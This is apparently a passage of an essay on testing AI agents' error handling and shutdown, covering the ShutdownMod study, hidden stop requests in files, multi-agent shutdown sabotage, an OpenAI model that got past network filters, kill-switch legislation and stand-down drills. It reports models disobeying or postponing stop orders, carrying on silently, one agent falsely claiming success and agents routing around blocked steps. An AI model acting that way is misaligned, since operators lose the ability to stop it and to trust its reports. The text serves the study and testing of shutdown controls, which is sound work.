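A model's output can change between runs without any fault, which makes it harder to compare a normal run with a faulted one. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-pro the same records twice, at the setting meant to minimise random variation. Its first choice of fault differed between the two runs in 48 per cent of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. A single pair of runs therefore cannot show that a fault caused a difference. If an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of normal runs and 70 per cent of faulted ones, a tester needs about 290 runs of each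 kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Replaying recorded responses reduces this variation but limits what the test can show. Xu replayed the models' responses, so the trials could isolate faults in the surrounding software but not show how a model would react to them. Mazumder and Lia replayed the tools' replies and let the agent respond freely. When the agent made a request not in the recording, their program sent it to the real tool.

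Silent failures, like that of the frozen pressure sensor, limit tests of error handling. An agent that receives an outdated population figure, for example, gets no error message to handle. To test for such failures, the tester has to know the correct answer in advance or change a reply to the agent in a way that a careful agent should notice.

Agents may also improvise when a step fails, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote and a tester can read. In the experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, one agent program tended to switch to a different tool after a failure, while the other two more often stopped using tools and answered anyway. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for its use of tools. Such answers appeared in 27 of the 450 faulted trials and 21 of the 450 matching trials without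 faults, so faults were not the main reason for them.

Agents also react differently to refusals. When a tool denied permission in Mazumder and Lia's experiments, one agent investigated for several steps and then reported the problem, while a weaker agent claimed to have succeeded. Most of the agents in these studies used small or older models, so newer ones may react differently. More capable agents may also find more ways around a blocked step, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

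A test of a safeguard has to keep tracking the agent after the safeguard blocks an action. Suppose a classifier stops an agent from emailing a confidential file outside the company. Using an invented file in place of the real one, the tester can leave the agent access to a shared folder that outsiders can read and watch what the agent does next. If the agent copies the file there, the classifier has blocked the email but has not kept the file inside the company.

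## Shutdown tests and emergency plans for AI

If an agent finds a way around a classifier, its operator may decide to shut it down. If the agent does not obey an order to stop, the operator needs a way to cut off its access to tools, accounts and computers. Whether or not the agent obeys, someone first has to notice the problem and decide to act in time.

Suppose an agent obeys 99 per cent of stop orders, the method of cutting access works 95 per cent of the time, and staff decide in time in 70 per cent of emergencies. (These numbers are invented.) If the three are independent, the chance of stopping the agent in time is

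0.70 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.70.

Quicker decisions would improve this result, but a more obedient model would hardly help. It is also optimistic to assume that the order and the access controls fail independently, because an agent that ignores the order may already have found a way around the controls.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got past network filters and contacted a public chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

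### Whether a model obeys

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to a stop request in the middle of a task. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one short, inserted the request and asked the model what it would do next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software; Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded conversations between developers and coding agents.

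The request came in six versions:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop

With ten positions in each recording, there were 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the digital signature, which would show whether the request came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as disobedience.

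On average, the models disobeyed 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 disobeyed at most 0.3 per cent on each. Some rates were much higher than the averages. Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 6.1 per cent of all requests on SWE-chat, but 18.2 per cent of the plain instructions to stop.

On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 per cent of the disobedient responses described the request as suspicious, although few of those models used the signature check. Other responses put the task first. The model Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

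On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the disobedient responses came after the check had confirmed that the request's signature was valid. These cases made up about 0.8 per cent of all requests in that collection. In nearly a fifth of all the disobedient responses there, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option. It is still reasonable to count these as failures, because a control program that acts only on the chosen option would leave the agent running.

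Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without signatures, and another in which they hid a stop request in files and data that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore a hidden request because anyone who can edit a file could have written it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
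|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for its operator, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so an attacker could have caused a spurious trip. Qwen ignored every hidden request and nearly half of the genuine ones. A test that measures only obedience would rank Gemini far above Qwen and miss Gemini's vulnerability to hidden requests. Across both benchmarks, in 77 per cent of the disobedient responses without signatures, the agent carried on without refusing or postponing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

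### Whether the models could recognise the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each conversation was a test. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, so the tests built from benchmarks were easy to recognise.

The judges gave SWE-chat conversations an average score of 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, so the request was a strong clue that they were tests. But the same judges gave a separate set of real conversations an average of 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial than real work. This is encouraging, although the judges were not the models under test, which may respond to different clues.

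On SWE-chat, four models each obeyed all 3,000 requests. The requests came from only 50 recorded sessions, with 60 in each, so they were not independent trials. By the formula for runs of successes, a model could still disobey at least one of the 60 requests in nearly 6 per cent of such sessions.

Even a perfect score would leave some questions unanswered. The experimenters blocked the agents' commands, and a model's reply that it is stopping does not prove that its processes have ended permanently. The tests also began when the shutdown request arrived, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have passed.

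Agents may also protect one another from shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a September 2026 study described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, tested whether 17 models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. They did so in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. This shows that testing agents one at a time can miss a way for a shutdown to fail. The setting was artificial, so the percentages do not predict how often such interference would happen at a company.

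### Cutting off access

With many agents, even a low rate of disobedience becomes a problem. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If each of that many agents independently disobeys 0.3 per cent of stop orders, an average of 3.6 will carry on after an order, and the chance that all of them stop is about 3 per cent. The operator therefore needs a way to stop agents without their cooperation.

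Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill". The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. It repeats the drill with agents working as a team. Agents get no access to the organisation's systems until they pass. The article gives no results from such a drill.

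A drill would have to cover more than the agent's own program. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is still pending. The article also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models.

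Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes a hypothetical failure in logistics. An operator withdraws a system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order. But another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article argues that defence programmes should show under stress that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process, and should confirm the result from independent records.

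A shutdown drill could start with a group of agents doing harmless work on a copy of the company's systems. The tester orders a stop, then tries every password and access pass the agents held to check that none still works. For several hours, the tester also watches the logs kept by the systems that receive the agents' requests, because an agent may have scheduled a task for later. One agent in the group should be a simple program written to ignore the order, because a drill in which every agent obeys doesn't test the means of cutting access.

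The drill can also measure how long agents keep their access after the shutdown order. Suppose 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, using passes that expire an hour after they are issued. If the operator can stop renewals but cannot cancel existing passes, each agent has an average of 30 minutes left, and together they can take 36,000 more actions. With five-minute passes, they can take 3,000.

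*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. A drill that only switched everything off would not have revealed that Anthropic was unable to cut off just the group named in the order.

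### Deciding in time

A working stop mechanism doesn't help if nobody uses it. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Massachusetts in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people walked past a marked stop button without pressing it, although the hazard was visible and nobody needed permission. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

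AI incidents are harder to recognise, and staff may not know whether they have the authority to stop an expensive run. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during one of its evaluations on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But in the OpenAI failure of 20 September, the run continued for more than two hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

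Governments have begun to rehearse such decisions through discussion exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The two-hour format is for 10 to 16 people, who take part without preparation. In these runs they played senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

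The players first learned of a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The agents were spreading through computer networks around the world and damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knew their motives. The players had to recommend a response each time.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. A response suited to an attack by China was incompatible with one for terrorists or a rogue agent, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the source. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They believed the United States had no such plan and had not built the means to carry one out.

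Many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, partly because the agents in the scenario had already spread very widely. The players operated no equipment, so the exercise could not show how long a shutdown would take. It was more useful for showing what a plan would need to contain.

Identifying the attacker may matter less for containment than for retaliation, since Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 attack without knowing its source. An emergency plan can therefore let staff isolate a machine immediately and determine who was responsible later.

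AI companies run private exercises too. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which carries an Axios report from October, says executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning covers agents that escape from a company's tests and people who misuse released models. Many insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

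These exercises concentrate on the political aftermath, especially how to educate members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, said that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing to brief Congress may be sensible, but it does not test whether night-shift staff can find every running copy of a model. The companies may also hold technical drills, but outsiders cannot judge them without published results.

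### What stopped AI systems in past incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies independently coded each incident, using rules he had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anyone had stopped the system, who had stopped it, and whether it could have been stopped.

Perez analysed 1,213 incidents and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, he asked whether legal authority or technical means were missing. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms and for harms from false information, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents.

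If this pattern is right, a law that only gives an official the power to order a shutdown will help least with agents, because their operators may be unable to carry out the order. Operators can often switch off a system that produces false information, but nobody has the authority to make them do it.

Incident records, like accident reports, leave out many successful attempts to stop AI systems, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often such attempts fail. Two language models can make the same mistake when they read the same incomplete news story, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Checking a sample of the records against operators' logs would help, but few operators publish their logs.

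### What the rules require

A rule can require a company to have a shutdown mechanism, to write a plan for using it, or to demonstrate that it works. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the mechanism.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a response in proportion to the danger. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

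The bill does not require companies to drill or test the mechanism beforehand. The department would check compliance after a company confirmed that it had carried out an emergency order, so the first full trial of a shutdown could take place during an emergency.

Under another clause, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds a broken shutdown command during its own drill can avoid a fine by repairing it in that time. But the 30 days start only when the company discovers the defect, so the clause gives it little reason to look for defects voluntarily.

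The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January.

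American agencies have gone further on testing, but only in voluntary guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that the federal standards institute and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026 for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend that companies test their controls before using them, with both people and AI systems trying to defeat them. They also recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls and monitors that stop working. Before restarting agents after an incident, companies should check that the shutdown mechanism and other safeguards work.

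California may eventually require repeated tests of AI shutdown mechanisms. Financial Express reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms, with independent organisations continually verifying that they work. The order does not yet impose such tests on any company.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify who may press the button and when, or what counts as a safe state.

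| Measure | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee on 26 November 2026 | A mechanism, with an audit only after an emergency order |
| Stop provision of the EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems | A mechanism |
| Practices from the three US agencies | Voluntary | A plan, tests before use and checks before a restart |
| California's executive order | Request for recommendations | A mechanism and repeated independent tests |

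Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

### The argument over compulsory drills

Supporters of compulsory drills can point to OpenAI's failed automatic stop, since a broken stop command is a latent fault. If drills are voluntary, a careful company pays for them while its competitors avoid the expense, and customers and regulators have to rely on each company's assurances. Jason Goldman, one of four experts advising California, has asked who verifies a company's safety claims and confirms that its model can be shut down.

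The most obvious objection to shutdown tests is that they interrupt work. A company could limit the interruption by stopping one part of its service at a time. If it divides its agents into 20 equal groups and stops one group for ten minutes each month, it loses as much work in a year as it would in a six-minute complete shutdown. But stopping one group does not show whether all 20 rely on the same login service, so the company would still need an occasional larger drill, perhaps on a full copy of the system.

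Disruption is harder to deal with when hospitals or power companies use the model. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* warns that a shutdown could interrupt critical services, and that the model's supplier and its customer may disagree about who has the authority to order one. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the department consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch to a backup or an earlier version of the system. These risks are reasons to warn customers and try the backup before a shutdown drill. They also strengthen the case for drills, because a hospital that cannot manage ten planned minutes without the model is in serious danger from an unplanned outage.

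An attacker who forges a remote stop command could shut down the service, much as hidden requests stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro. A drill should therefore include forged stop commands, which the system must reject.

Critics can also argue that compulsory drills would produce rehearsed compliance. Staff can prepare for an announced drill, and a company may practise only what the rule describes, as happened when black-start tests left out the transformer on the route. Models may learn to recognise drills, particularly if records of earlier ones end up in their training data.

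Rehearsal can make a model look more obedient than it is and shorten the time staff take to decide, so some drills need to come without warning. It has less effect on tests of whether access has been cut off, because a system that rejects a revoked credential does so whether or not the agent recognised the drill. However, an agent that prepared for the drill could have hidden a second credential or a copy of itself, so testers would have to search for those.

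Drills also cannot help with models that anyone can download. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's out. This limits what a law can achieve, but lawmakers can still require a company to show that it can stop the agents it runs.

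Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, supports effective shutdown capabilities, but she argues in Zee News' *AI goes rogue?* that the demand for a big off switch lets the industry avoid the structural problem of companies giving agents tools and credentials they do not need. A stand-down drill can also help with this problem, because it requires the operator to list every credential the agents hold. The operator can then withdraw the unnecessary ones without waiting for an emergency.
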